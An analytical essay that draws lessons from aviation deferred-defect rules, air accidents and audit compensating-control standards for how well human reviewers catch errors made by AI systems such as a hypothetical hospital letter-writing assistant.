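| Position light for a wing anti-ice valve | Check that the valve works before flying in icing | 10 days | A check beforehand |
| Automatic shutoff for centre-tank fuel pumps, with fuel in the tank | Watch the warning lights and switch the pumps off | 10 days | Crew vigilance |
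| Ground proximity warning system | Use alternate procedures | 2 flight-days | Crew vigilance |

The draft's chapter on ice and rain protection gives a rough idea of how often each kind of condition is used. It contains 57 separate permissions, counting each option for the same item. Seventeen require the aircraft to stay out of known or forecast icing, and another two restrict flight in rain. Seven replace a broken indicator light with a check that the equipment it monitors still works. Seven more have no written condition beyond the number of units that must still work. The other 24 use a mixture of measures, such as relying on a second device, locking a valve in position, limiting airspeed or having the crew operate something by hand.

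None of the 57 explicitly makes watching for danger the main safeguard, although some depend on it in practice. An airline may fly a 737 with a broken ice detector for up to 120 days without meeting any conditions, which presumably leaves the pilots to notice ice themselves. But the FAA marks the detector as equipment that only some 737s have, so a crew without a working one is in the same position as pilots whose aircraft never had one.

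Avoiding ice takes some vigilance too, because forecasts can be wrong. But the dispatcher and captain make the main decision on the ground, when they have time to change the route or cancel the flight. The crew has to notice ice and get away from it only if the plan fails.

Ice and rain are also unusually easy to avoid, whereas every flight has to come close to the ground, which may be why several navigation entries rely more on the crew. The ground proximity warning system alerts pilots when they fly dangerously close to terrain. When it is broken, the master list calls for "alternate procedures", which the airline must set out in its own list. These presumably require the crew to monitor their height and position more closely. The airline must repair the system within two flight-days, meaning days on which the aircraft starts at least one flight.

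The FAA seems to allow less time for repairs when procedures are the only substitute for the broken equipment. Some 737s have one system that detects wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) ahead of the aircraft and another that reacts once the aircraft encounters it. If the first system fails, the airline has three days to repair it when relying on alternate procedures alone, but ten days when the second system also works.

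The fuel pump entry is an exception to this pattern. The automatic shutoff stops the pumps in the centre tank when fuel runs low, because a pump that runs dry can overheat. If the shutoff fails, the airline has ten days to repair it, whether the airline leaves the tank empty, which removes the danger, or fills the tank and relies on the crew to switch the pumps off.

However, an airline that relies on the crew must meet strict conditions. The draft lists eleven for the 737-600 and later models. The low-pressure lights and the fuel gauge must work. The pumps must stay off unless someone is in the cockpit to watch the lights. The crew must switch both pumps off at the first sign of low pressure, or when the fuel falls to 1,000 pounds in the climb or cruise, or 3,000 pounds in the descent.

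The crew therefore has a specific signal to look for and a set response. OpenAI's customers had neither when the company advised them to stop ChatGPT agent if something seemed suspicious. But the 737 entry contains no estimate of how often crews switch the pumps off in time.

The number of entries also doesn't measure how often passengers depend on a vigilant crew, because airlines may defer some items every week and others almost never. Nor is a single chapter a fair sample of the whole list. At most, the count suggests that the FAA often requires avoiding a hazard where that is practical.

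### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FAA counts an item as inoperative if it fails to do its job or does not consistently work within its approved limits, so an intermittent fault counts. EASA uses almost the same definition in *ED Decision 2020/012/R* (2020). An airline usually stops using an inoperative item. For example, if one of a 737's radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, is inoperative, the airline must deactivate it, and the crew may not use the associated autopilot for the approach and landing.

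The hospital's assistant would probably be inoperative by this definition, unless someone had approved its error rate. If it were inoperative, the hospital would have to stop using it to write doses. Instead, the hospital keeps it running and relies on the doctor to catch its errors. Pilots know they cannot use a deactivated altimeter, but the doctor gets no such warning about any particular letter.

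The limits of an AI defect are also often unclear. A dispatcher can compare a route with an icing forecast, but nobody can predict which questions a chat assistant will answer with an invented fact. A company can still avoid some of the risk. The hospital could have the assistant leave every dose blank for the doctor to fill in, which would be similar to keeping an aircraft out of icing. This works because wrong doses occur in an identifiable part of the letter. The errors of an agent that can send emails, make purchases and edit files would be much harder to contain.

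Aircraft and AI systems also differ in how they can be repaired. A mechanic who replaces a valve returns the aircraft to its approved design, and the airline can usually find out when the part will arrive. An AI developer may not know how to eliminate a defect such as hallucination, and there may never have been a version without it. Retraining might reduce the errors or introduce different ones. A company could set a date on which its permission to use the system expires, but it could not promise to fix the defect by then. Some aircraft repairs can also wait a long time. The 737 draft lets airlines leave certain nonessential flight-recorder functions broken until the next heavy maintenance visit, when they must be repaired.

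Finally, an airline needs the FAA's approval for its list, while an organisation that deploys AI can usually approve its own exceptions. The managers who want the savings from a letter-writing assistant may also decide how many errors are acceptable. Medical devices are a partial exception, because the FDA reviews many of them before they go on sale.

Outside approval does not guarantee that an exception is safe. Until August 2023, airlines could fly the 737 MAX with an engine anti-ice valve locked open, which kept hot air flowing to the engine's inlet. The FAA then withdrew that permission in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, because it needed further analysis of whether continued use would cause part of the inlet to fail. But the withdrawal applied to every US airline flying the aircraft, and each had to remove the permission from its own list even if it had never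 had a problem with it.

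## Aircraft accidents in which the crew was the safeguard

Accident investigators have studied several flights on which pilots had to compensate for a technical fault but failed to. In São Paulo in 2007 and Madrid in 2008, the airline had deferred repair of a fault under its minimum equipment list (MEL). Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing had assumed, when it sought approval for the design, that pilots would correct a certain failure if it occurred.

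### Spanair 5022: a deferred heater and a silent warning

On 20 August 2008, the pilots of a Spanair MD-82 were about to take off from Madrid when they noticed an impossible air temperature reading, which reached 104°C. The reading came from a probe outside the aircraft. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off it, should run only in flight but was running on the ground. The pilots taxied back and called for mechanics.

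Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, reconstructed what followed in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011). A mechanic found an entry in the minimum equipment list (MEL) that let the aircraft fly for up to ten days with the probe's heater out of order if it avoided known or forecast icing. The mechanics pulled the heater's circuit breaker, labelled the temperature display inoperative and released the aircraft.

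The pilots then prepared for take-off again but never extended the flaps and slats, the panels that give a wing enough lift at low speed. The captain had interrupted a checklist just before that item by asking the first officer to request permission to taxi. The pilots could have noticed the omission during two later checklists, but in the last one the first officer read out "eleven", the planned flap angle in degrees, while the flaps were at zero.

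A warning should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but did not. The aircraft stalled as it left the ground, climbed to about 40 feet and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

The heater and the take-off warning both depend on an electrical switch called relay R2-5, which signals whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. On the ground, it should turn the heater off and enable the warning. If the whole relay stuck in its flight position, the probe would heat up and the warning would not sound. This would explain both faults, but CIAIAC could not establish that it happened.

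Investigators recovered the relay and examined it three times between 2009 and 2011. They eventually found that the two contacts controlling the heater had at some point melted together and separated again. A weak bond between the contacts would also explain why the fault came and went. The flight recorder showed six episodes of overheating in three days, and mechanics had twice tried and failed to reproduce the problem.

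But the relay has four separate sets of contacts. When the investigators clamped the heater's contacts together, the set that controls the take-off warning still worked. A failed coil or a loss of power would have affected all four sets, but the coil worked in the tests, and engine data indicated that the relay had power before take-off.

Maintenance records make a connection between the overheated probe and the silent take-off warning more plausible. Between 2000 and 2008, airlines sent Boeing, which had taken over responsibility for the MD-82, 103 reports of suspect probe readings or related relay faults. CIAIAC set aside 13 that did not involve overheating and linked 72 of the other 90 to relay R2-5. Boeing also knew of six cases in which a probe overheated and the take-off warning failed its test. Replacing the relay fixed four of them. A faulty relay can therefore probably cause both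 problems, but this doesn't show that it did so in Madrid. CIAIAC concluded that the relay had probably caused the overheating, but that it was unknown why the warning had not sounded. The crash and fire had destroyed much of the wiring that might have settled the question.

The mechanics disconnected a working heater and left a probably faulty relay in place. The deferral therefore probably treated a symptom, regardless of what kept the warning from sounding.

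Disconnecting the heater could also have hidden a more serious fault. In a ground test on a similar aircraft, US investigators cut the power to R2-5, which disabled the take-off warning. The only sign they saw in the cockpit was a high probe temperature. When they also pulled the heater's breaker, that sign disappeared.

Spanair was not allowed to fly with the take-off warning out of order, but its pilots had to test the warning only before the first flight of the day. None of the six overheating episodes occurred on a first flight. In 1987, after a similar crash in Detroit, the manufacturer had recommended testing the warning before every flight. Spanair's minimum equipment list allowed flights with a certain parking-brake indicator broken only if the take-off warning worked, but the entry for the probe heater did not mention the warning.

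One remedy would be to make airlines find the cause of a fault before deferring it. EASA told CIAIAC that this would bring no safety benefit if airlines used the MEL correctly. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, a summary of the investigation, describes Spanair's use of the MEL as incorrect. EASA's position makes sense if each MEL entry keeps the aircraft safe whatever the cause of the fault. The heater entry covered the loss of heating, but not other failures with the same cause. A test of the take-off warning would have covered that gap without a diagnosis, and CIAIAC argued that the entry should include one. In October 2008, EASA required airlines flying this family of aircraft to test the warning before every flight.

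The hospital could make a similar mistake with its letter-writing assistant. If some doses are out of date because the assistant reads an old copy of the record, the allergies it lists may be out of date too. A doctor told to check only the doses would leave the allergy errors in the letters.

The accident also shows how each of two safeguards can be used to excuse weakness in the other. Regulators had classed take-off warnings of that generation as non-essential because they expected pilots to normally set the flaps correctly, with the warning only as a backup. As a result, a single failure could disable the warning without the pilots knowing. CIAIAC concluded from the history of such accidents that pilots alone are not an adequate barrier against this kind of mistake, and recommended that regulators treat the warning as essential.

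### TAM 3054: the procedure for a missing reverser

On 17 July 2007, an Airbus A320 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM ran off a wet runway at Congonhas airport in São Paulo and hit a building, killing all 187 people on board and 12 on the ground. Its right engine's thrust reverser was deactivated, as the minimum equipment list (MEL) allowed. A reverser directs an engine's thrust forwards to help slow the aircraft after landing.

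To land with one thrust reverser deactivated, the pilots had to follow a special procedure for the two thrust levers. In flight, an A320's automatic thrust system can vary the power while the levers stay in the CLIMB position. Just before touchdown, a pilot has to pull both back to IDLE. According to the FAA's *Thrust Lever Position during Landing with One Deactivated Thrust Reverser* (2007), this disconnects the automatic thrust and allows the automatic brakes and ground spoilers to work. The spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to press the aircraft onto its wheels.

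Under an earlier procedure, the pilot selected reverse only on the engine with the working reverser and left the other lever at IDLE. This gave better braking, but pilots sometimes set the levers wrongly. A few months before the accident, Airbus had told pilots to move both levers to reverse, even though only one reverser would respond. The new procedure added up to 55 metres to the calculated landing distance.

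| | Left lever (working reverser) | Right lever (deactivated reverser) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier procedure | IDLE, then reverse | IDLE |
| Procedure in force | IDLE, then reverse | IDLE, then reverse |
| Recorded at Congonhas | IDLE, then reverse | CLIMB throughout |

The right lever was in CLIMB, so the automatic system increased that engine's thrust to maintain the aircraft's speed. When the pilot selected reverse on the left engine, the system disconnected and the right engine stayed at its last setting. The spoilers did not rise, and the automatic brakes did not engage. The misplaced lever reduced the aircraft's stopping power far more than the deactivated reverser alone would have, and it also kept one engine pushing the aircraft forwards.

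The pilots had no effective alert that one thrust lever was in reverse and the other in CLIMB. They noticed that the spoilers had not risen but did not connect this with the lever in CLIMB. They probably blamed the slippery runway for the poor braking, according to findings by Brazil's accident investigators, CENIPA, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

CENIPA could not determine why the lever data showed CLIMB. It did not rule out a fault in the thrust control system, but gave more attention to the possibility that the captain had tried to use the earlier procedure and had forgotten the right lever. The captain may have wanted to avoid the extra 55 metres on a short, wet runway. The pilots knew the current procedure because they had followed it on the previous flight. Cockpit transcripts reported by FlightGlobal show that they also knew which reverser was out of order.

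Other flights better support the idea that a compensating procedure can create a new error. The FAA counted at least three accidents or incidents, including this one, in which pilots of an A320 with one deactivated reverser left that engine's lever in CLIMB. The earlier procedure made this slip easier because it treated the levers differently, and a pilot who no longer needed one lever could forget to pull it back. However, nobody has published the number of landings with a deactivated reverser alongside these events, so it is impossible to say how much the procedure raised the risk.

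Airbus's revised procedure removed that difference but lengthened the landing distance, which gave pilots a reason to go back to the old method. If CENIPA's suspicion about the captain is right, it was wrong to assume that pilots would follow the new procedure once they knew it. Broader evidence against that assumption is that this aircraft's crews used five different landing procedures while its reverser was deactivated.

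The responses to the accident varied in how much they relied on pilots. The FAA recommended that dispatchers add a reminder to the flight release telling pilots to bring both levers to IDLE. TAM went further and stopped landing at Congonhas without two working reversers, according to ATW's *TAM reverses thrust reverser policy*. Brazil's regulator had been considering such a requirement since at least April 2006 but did not make it a formal rule until May 2008.

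Checks on an AI system can introduce errors too. If the hospital made doctors retype every dose to make sure they had read it, some would mistype doses the assistant had got right.

### The 737 MAX and the assumption of immediate action

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had. These engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The software could act on a reading from either of two sensors, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

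Boeing knew that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would respond as follows:

- They would recognise the problem from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the extra force needed on the control column.
- They would pull back on the column and use switches on the control wheel to trim the nose back up.
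- If the unwanted movement continued, they would carry out a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included moving two cutout switches to stop the electric trim and then trimming by hand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. The assumption did not specify a reaction time in seconds.

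Boeing tested pilots' response in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The test was much easier than the real failure, in which the false sensor reading also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. These warnings pointed to several possible problems and different checklists.

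Pilots faced this combination on three flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. The captain turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

A different crew flew the same aircraft next, on 29 October 2018. MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed against each movement but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

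On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure soon after take-off. The first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began trimming against it roughly 12 seconds after it started. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately. The pilots later discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, the flight data indicated that the electric trim was on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

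The first Lion Air flight shows that a crew could handle the failure, but Boeing's hazard rating depended on trained crews in general responding correctly and promptly. The three crews all responded differently. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It also criticised the FAA's guidance, which allowed manufacturers to assume a correct response but did not give clear directions on how to account for several alerts at once.

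The weakness dated back to at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the aviation industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but regulators still did not require manufacturers to use them. Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop ways of testing assumptions about pilots and to make them part of certification. It also wanted manufacturers of other airliners to re-examine safety assessments that relied on immediate and appropriate action by the crew.

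Regulators first tried to improve the pilots' response. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new text in the 737 MAX flight manual that described the signs of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight once they had used them. The directive did not alter MCAS, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed four months later.

Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, with software that compared the two sensors and limited how often MCAS could act. Pilots also received revised procedures and new training, but the software change mattered most because one faulty sensor could no longer activate MCAS.

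### How representative these accidents are

Investigators rarely examine flights on which a deferred fault caused no trouble, so their reports do not show how often crews cope with such faults. Airlines defer faults routinely, and accidents connected with them are rare. On the flight before the crash, the TAM pilots had landed safely with the same reverser deactivated. Calculating a sound accident rate would require knowing how many flights are made with deferred faults, and there seems to be no reliable published total.

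A review of investigation reports in Aviation Maintenance Magazine gives some idea of what goes wrong, though not how often. In half of the MEL-related events it covered, the aircraft had departed in breach of the list. In another 17%, the operator had no approved list. Ambiguous or incomplete lists accounted for 21%, and errors in applying or managing a list for the remaining 12%. Many of these events therefore happened because people didn't follow the rules, not because the rules were weak. TAM 3054 is more troubling because the rules permitted the flight.

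Flying can be safe even when crews make mistakes. CIAIAC cites audits in which cockpit observers recorded an average of 1.85 departures from procedure per flight, very few of which had any consequences. It also found 52 reports in a NASA database from pilots who had received a take-off configuration warning and avoided an accident. Most of them had probably overlooked something, as the Spanair pilots did, but unlike the Spanair pilots they were warned.

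## When auditors let one control make up for another

When a US company relies on one check because another has failed, its auditor has to find out whether the remaining check works and how small an error it would catch. The auditor may not assume that the employees who check the accounts will do so correctly, whereas FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond correctly to a fault.

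The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep a company's published accounts reliable. Managers assess these controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them.

### Deficiencies and material weaknesses

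A control might be a rule that two people approve every large payment, or a monthly comparison of the company's records with its bank statements. A control has a deficiency if its design or operation does not let employees, in the normal course of their work, prevent or detect errors in time.

A material weakness is a more serious deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. Roughly, a misstatement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A "reasonable possibility" can be well under 50%, and the auditor doesn't have to quantify it. If there is even one material weakness, the auditor must report that the company's internal control is not effective. The company can keep doing business, but its investors know about the problem.

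A deficiency's severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, not on whether one has occurred. A company can therefore have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct. For the same reason, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts must still test a control directly before concluding that it works. By this standard, a hospital could not use a lack of patient complaints as proof that its doctors' checks work.

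Auditors also have to consider how deficiencies combine. Suppose a company does not check invoices against deliveries and lets one clerk add new suppliers without approval. Either gap might be tolerable alone, but together they would let the clerk invent a supplier and bill the company for goods that never arrived.

The auditor needs evidence for these judgements too. When the PCAOB (2026) inspected the audit firm BDO USA, it criticised an audit of a real estate company with a deficient control. BDO had concluded that a misstatement was unlikely, but had done no work to support that conclusion.

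### How small an error the control must catch

A compensating control can keep a deficiency from counting as a material weakness only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. In auditing, a control's precision is the size of the smallest error it can reliably detect. The original deficiency still exists, and the auditor must still report it to management in writing.

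Suppose a manufacturer's accounting software is supposed to block duplicate invoices but sometimes records one twice. The auditor considers misstatements material at $2 million. The company argues that it has a compensating control, because each month the finance director compares spending with the budget and investigates any difference above $5 million.

One month, the software records a $3 million invoice twice, so spending that would have matched the budget appears $3 million too high. This error is material, but the director ignores it because the difference is below $5 million. The review cannot make up for the faulty software, however carefully the director works. The auditor could have concluded this before any duplicate appeared, provided there was a reasonable possibility of one that large.

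If the company lowers the threshold to $500,000, the director will have to investigate the same duplicate. The review may now be precise enough, but the new threshold does not prove it. The director is comparing two totals, and an error can be larger than the difference between them:

- If the factory happened to spend $2.8 million less than planned that month, the $3 million duplicate would put it only $200,000 over budget.
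- Six duplicates of $400,000, one a month, would add up to $2.4 million without ever crossing the threshold.
- If the company based its budget on last year's spending, and last year's figures also contained duplicates, new ones would look normal.

The company could catch more of these errors by comparing spending supplier by supplier and adding up the differences over the year. PCAOB staff discussed such reviews in Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 (2013). According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, which summarises the alert for audit firms, a review's precision can depend on how finely it breaks down the figures, how predictable the expected result is, what triggers an investigation and how consistently people perform it.

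The director also needs accurate spending reports and has to find out what caused each difference. An auditor who checks only the threshold would miss a director who accepts any explanation the factory offers. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a similar gap in the audit of an industrial company. The company compared the costs it had added to its long-lived assets with its budget, but KPMG did not evaluate how the reviewer investigated the differences. KPMG also relied on a separate control to keep the reviewer's reports accurate, but only asked questions to establish that this control covered those reports.

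A precise control may still cover too few kinds of error. A review that catches wrong prices, for instance, may miss a sales order that nobody approved. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes a company whose main control was supposed to detect inaccurate and unauthorised sales orders and prices. The compensating controls did not address all of those risks, and the auditors failed to notice.

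### Whether the check works and whether anyone does it

Auditors test both the design of a control and its operation. A control is designed effectively if it would work when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. The review with the $5 million threshold fails the test of design, so the auditor would have no reason to check how diligently the director performs it.

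Operating effectiveness means people carry out the control as designed and have the authority and competence to do it properly. An inexperienced accountant standing in for the director might complete every step without recognising a suspicious payment. A more experienced accountant might recognise it but lack the power to make the factory correct its records. In both cases the control would be deficient, even if the written procedure was sound.

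Auditors often do a walkthrough to understand how a control works. They follow one transaction through the company's systems and question the staff who handle it. At the manufacturer, an auditor could follow an invoice from its arrival to the monthly spending report and ask the director what would happen if the total looked wrong.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are:

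1. **Inquiry:** asking the director how the review works.
2. **Observation:** watching the director do it.
3. **Inspection:** reading the director's notes and the factory's replies.
4. **Re-performance:** repeating the review from the same reports and comparing the results.

Auditors cannot show that a control is effective just by asking people about it. They need more evidence when the risk is higher, for example because the account has a history of errors, the control requires difficult judgements or a key employee has left. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to be less risky than those that depend on a person, as long as the company manages its computer systems well. An organisation that relies on a person to catch a known AI defect would therefore need strong evidence that the person catches it.

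A control doesn't have to work perfectly. It could still be effective if the director missed one month's review, although the auditor would have to consider what the lapse meant. But auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

### Why a sign-off proves little

According to the Center for Audit Quality's summary of Practice Alert 11, confirming that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. Because a reviewer can sign without reading the figures, auditors typically look for evidence of how the reviewer identified and investigated significant differences, and what the reviewer concluded.

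In another of the BDO audits, the client was a healthcare company preparing to sell some of its businesses. Its staff reviewed estimates of what the assets would sell for but missed that some broke accounting rules by valuing assets at less than zero or recording a loss larger than the assets' recorded value. BDO tested the reviews but did not notice that the reviewers had not done the required check against those rules. After the PCAOB inspected the audit, the company corrected a material misstatement and BDO changed its opinion on the company's controls.

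Auditors do not always meet the standard. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 56 KPMG audits that covered internal control and found serious failures to test controls sufficiently in 4 of them. The figures were 8 of 58 in 2024 and 6 of 52 in 2023. Inspectors chose most of these audits for their higher risk, so the figures are not error rates for KPMG's work as a whole. But they suggest that even trained auditors sometimes accept a review without establishing what the reviewer did.

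Companies object that auditors ask for too much proof. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) draws on 32 interviews with accounting staff at eight companies and with their auditors. Many of the company staff complained that documenting reviews in ever more detail kept raising costs without noticeably improving the reviews. Detailed notes on a subjective judgement also tended to raise questions that required more notes.

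These interviewees stood to benefit from less paperwork, and the researchers did not interview regulators. Still, the complaint is plausible, since a doctor who had to justify every dose in writing would have less time to check the next one. Re-performance avoids some of this burden because someone else does the extra work. It also suits doses better than many accounting estimates, because a checker can usually find the correct dose in the patient's record.

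Fogarty and colleagues also warn that pressure can bias a reviewer. A manager who needs to meet an earnings target may discount bad news. Similarly, a doctor with a full waiting room has a reason to find the draft acceptable.

### Stricter rules for payment cards

AS 2201 lets an auditor take a compensating control into account whatever the reason for the deficiency. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) is stricter. It lets organisations that handle payment-card data, such as shops and payment processors, use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents them from meeting a requirement as written.

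The substitute must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and go "above and beyond" the organisation's existing duties under the standard. For example, organisations must encrypt certain administrators' passwords when sending them over a network. An organisation that cannot do this may not substitute complex passwords, because the standard already requires them and an attacker who intercepts an unencrypted password can read it however complex it is.

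An organisation may, however, use a measure that the standard requires elsewhere but not for the item in question, and it can combine existing measures with new ones. If a supplier has not yet released a security update, for example, the organisation might isolate the affected part of its network, admit only the devices that need access and monitor all traffic to the weak point.

The organisation uses the worksheet in Appendix C of the standard to record the constraint, the objective of the original requirement, the substitute control and any added risk. It must also explain how it tested the substitute and will maintain it. An assessor reviews the substitute at every annual assessment. The organisation can't use a new control to excuse a task it has already missed.

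In June 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council published further guidance on compensating controls. An assessor who helped design or implement a control must not assess it. The Council also warns that an assessor may be unable to confirm that a control works if the documentation is incomplete. Organisations that could meet a requirement but prefer another method must use a separate procedure, which the Council intends for those with mature risk management.

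### What the doctor's signature would prove

The signature on one of the hospital's letters shows who released it. An auditor would probably start with how the check is designed to find out whether the signing doctors are an adequate safeguard.

If the hospital tells doctors only to read and sign each draft, the design is weak. A doctor may notice a tenfold overdose because the number looks absurd. But a dose from before the patient's last appointment looks normal, because it was correct until recently. Unless the doctor remembers the change, only the prescribing record will reveal the mistake. Like the $5 million threshold, this check can miss serious errors even when a competent person follows the procedure exactly. The hospital could improve it by telling doctors to compare every dose with the record.

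COSO, a US body that publishes a widely used framework for internal control, makes a similar distinction in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). In its example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. A manager who approves the matches from the AI's output alone is relying on the AI, unlike one who repeats the matching for all or some of the entries. Likewise, a doctor who reads only the draft is relying on the assistant, whose errors the doctor is supposed to catch.

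The hospital would then need evidence that doctors follow the improved procedure:

| Kind of evidence | What the hospital could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask doctors whether they check every dose | They may overestimate how often they do |
| Observation | Watch them check letters | They may take more care while someone is watching |
| Inspection | Use computer logs to see whether they opened the record and what they changed | Opening the record does not prove that they compared the doses |
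| Re-performance | Have a pharmacist check the doses in signed letters | Wrong doses are rare, so a small sample reveals little |

The pharmacist would also need the original drafts, because the signed letters do not show which errors the doctors corrected. In a sample of 1,000 letters, the assistant would have written a wrong dose in about five. If the doctors corrected four of them, the hospital still could not tell whether they had checked well or been lucky. It would learn more quickly by adding known errors to the drafts they check.

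The hospital might also fail to meet two other requirements of the payment-card rules. It might not have a legitimate constraint that prevented it from repairing the assistant, and the signature might not go "above and beyond" if doctors had always had to check and sign their letters. The hospital could reply that checking a machine's draft is a new task, since doctors used to write the letters themselves. It would then have to show that it had given them enough time to do it. Or it could add a new safeguard, such as asking pharmacists who already check prescriptions on the wards to check the letters too.

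Someone other than the designer of the doctors' check should decide whether it works. The hospital would also have to repeat its tests, because an update from the supplier could change the errors the assistant makes. COSO advises organisations to treat such updates as possible changes in risk and to reassess before the updates affect operations.

### Harms without an agreed threshold

The auditor could reject the $5 million threshold because material misstatements started at $2 million. The hospital has no such figure, because the harm from a wrong dose depends on the drug, the patient and whether anyone notices before the patient takes it. If the hospital treated every dangerous overdose as material, no human check would be reliable enough.

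Money is also easier to add up than harm to patients. If a company overstates one customer's debt by $1 million and understates another's by the same amount, the total owed is still correct, but a dose that is too high for one patient does not cancel out one that is too low for another.

Some uses of AI fit the auditors' approach. If a company uses AI to match invoices with payments, its auditor can still apply the $2 million threshold. Outside financial reporting, people often have no common measure for the harm. An AI system might invent a legal case, reveal a customer's address or unfairly reject a job applicant, and a tolerable rate for one of these errors is little help in setting a rate for the others.

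COSO suggests that organisations may need a new definition of "control failure", because generative AI does not produce the same output every time. It expects them to rely more on tolerances that combine several measures. Someone still has to choose those tolerances, and two hospitals with the same assistant and equally careful doctors could reach opposite decisions because one accepts one outdated dose per 10,000 letters and the other accepts none.

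## How often the overseer must be right

Once the hospital has chosen how many wrong doses it will tolerate, arithmetic gives the share its doctors must catch. The number of errors that should get past them, on average, is:

**Expected escapes = N × q × (1 − c)**

N is the number of letters, q is the defect rate (the share of drafts with a wrong dose) and c is the catch rate. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the same formula to institutions such as patent offices, whose reviewers face a growing volume of AI-written submissions.

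At a defect rate of 1 in 200, 100 of the hospital's 20,000 monthly letters are defective. If the doctors catch 85% of them, 15 wrong doses reach patients each month. The hospital and the doctors' catch rates are hypothetical, so these results illustrate the calculation and don't estimate how well real doctors check.

If the hospital tolerates an uncaught wrong dose in a share t of all its letters, c must be at least 1 − t/q. Tolerating one a month makes t 1 in 20,000, so the doctors must catch 99% of wrong doses. If the hospital tolerated five a month, they would need to catch 95%.

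Even a 99% catch rate would allow an average of one escape a month. If the misses were independent, about one month in four would still have two or more. To have at most one escape in 95% of months, the hospital would need a catch rate of about 99.6%.

The share of errors the doctors must catch depends on how many the assistant makes. With 100 errors a month, they can miss only one in a hundred and still meet the target of one missed error a month. If the supplier cut the errors to 10 a month, they could miss one in ten.

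High catch rates also take time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a model from search theory in which each extra minute of checking reduces the remaining chance of a miss by the same proportion. If a doctor needs one minute on average to find a wrong dose, catching 85% of wrong doses takes 1.9 minutes per letter and catching 99% takes 4.6 minutes. Over a month, that is about 630 hours of checking compared with 1,535. The model assumes that the doctor would eventually find every error, which is too optimistic for outdated doses if the doctor reads only the draft.

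### Noticing, judging and acting

To catch a wrong dose, a doctor has to notice that something may be wrong, judge correctly that it is, and fix it before the letter goes out. Every letter goes to a doctor, so the catch rate is the product of the success rates at these three steps, each measured only on the errors that reached that step.

Doctors who succeed 95% of the time at each of three steps catch only 86% of the errors. To catch 99%, they can fail no more than about once in 300 attempts at each step.

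Gaube and colleagues list conditions that help explain where a check fails. An overseer can notice an error only if there is some sign of it, and nothing in the draft shows that a dose is outdated. Judgement depends partly on experience and prior beliefs, so a doctor who sees that a dose differs from the record may wrongly assume that a specialist has just changed it. Overseers can act only if they have the authority and willingness to intervene and it is still possible to do so. If a doctor notices the error and emails the specialist but signs the letter anyway, the check has still failed.

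People can also notice an error and not act on it, even when nothing prevents them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos flagged 44% of planted errors but rarely revised their own ratings.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation based on the US food-assistance programme, models finding errors and fixing them separately. In the main scenario, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags, which removes 64% of detectable errors. With either rate lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 21 when either rate was raised to 100%. Weak correction therefore reduced the number of jurisdictions meeting their target as much as weak detection did. Even flagging every detectable error did not help with types of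 error the AI could not detect.

The hospital would need to know which step was failing before it spent money on a remedy. Putting the prescribing record beside the draft would help doctors notice outdated doses, but it would not help a doctor who noticed one and could not reach the specialist.

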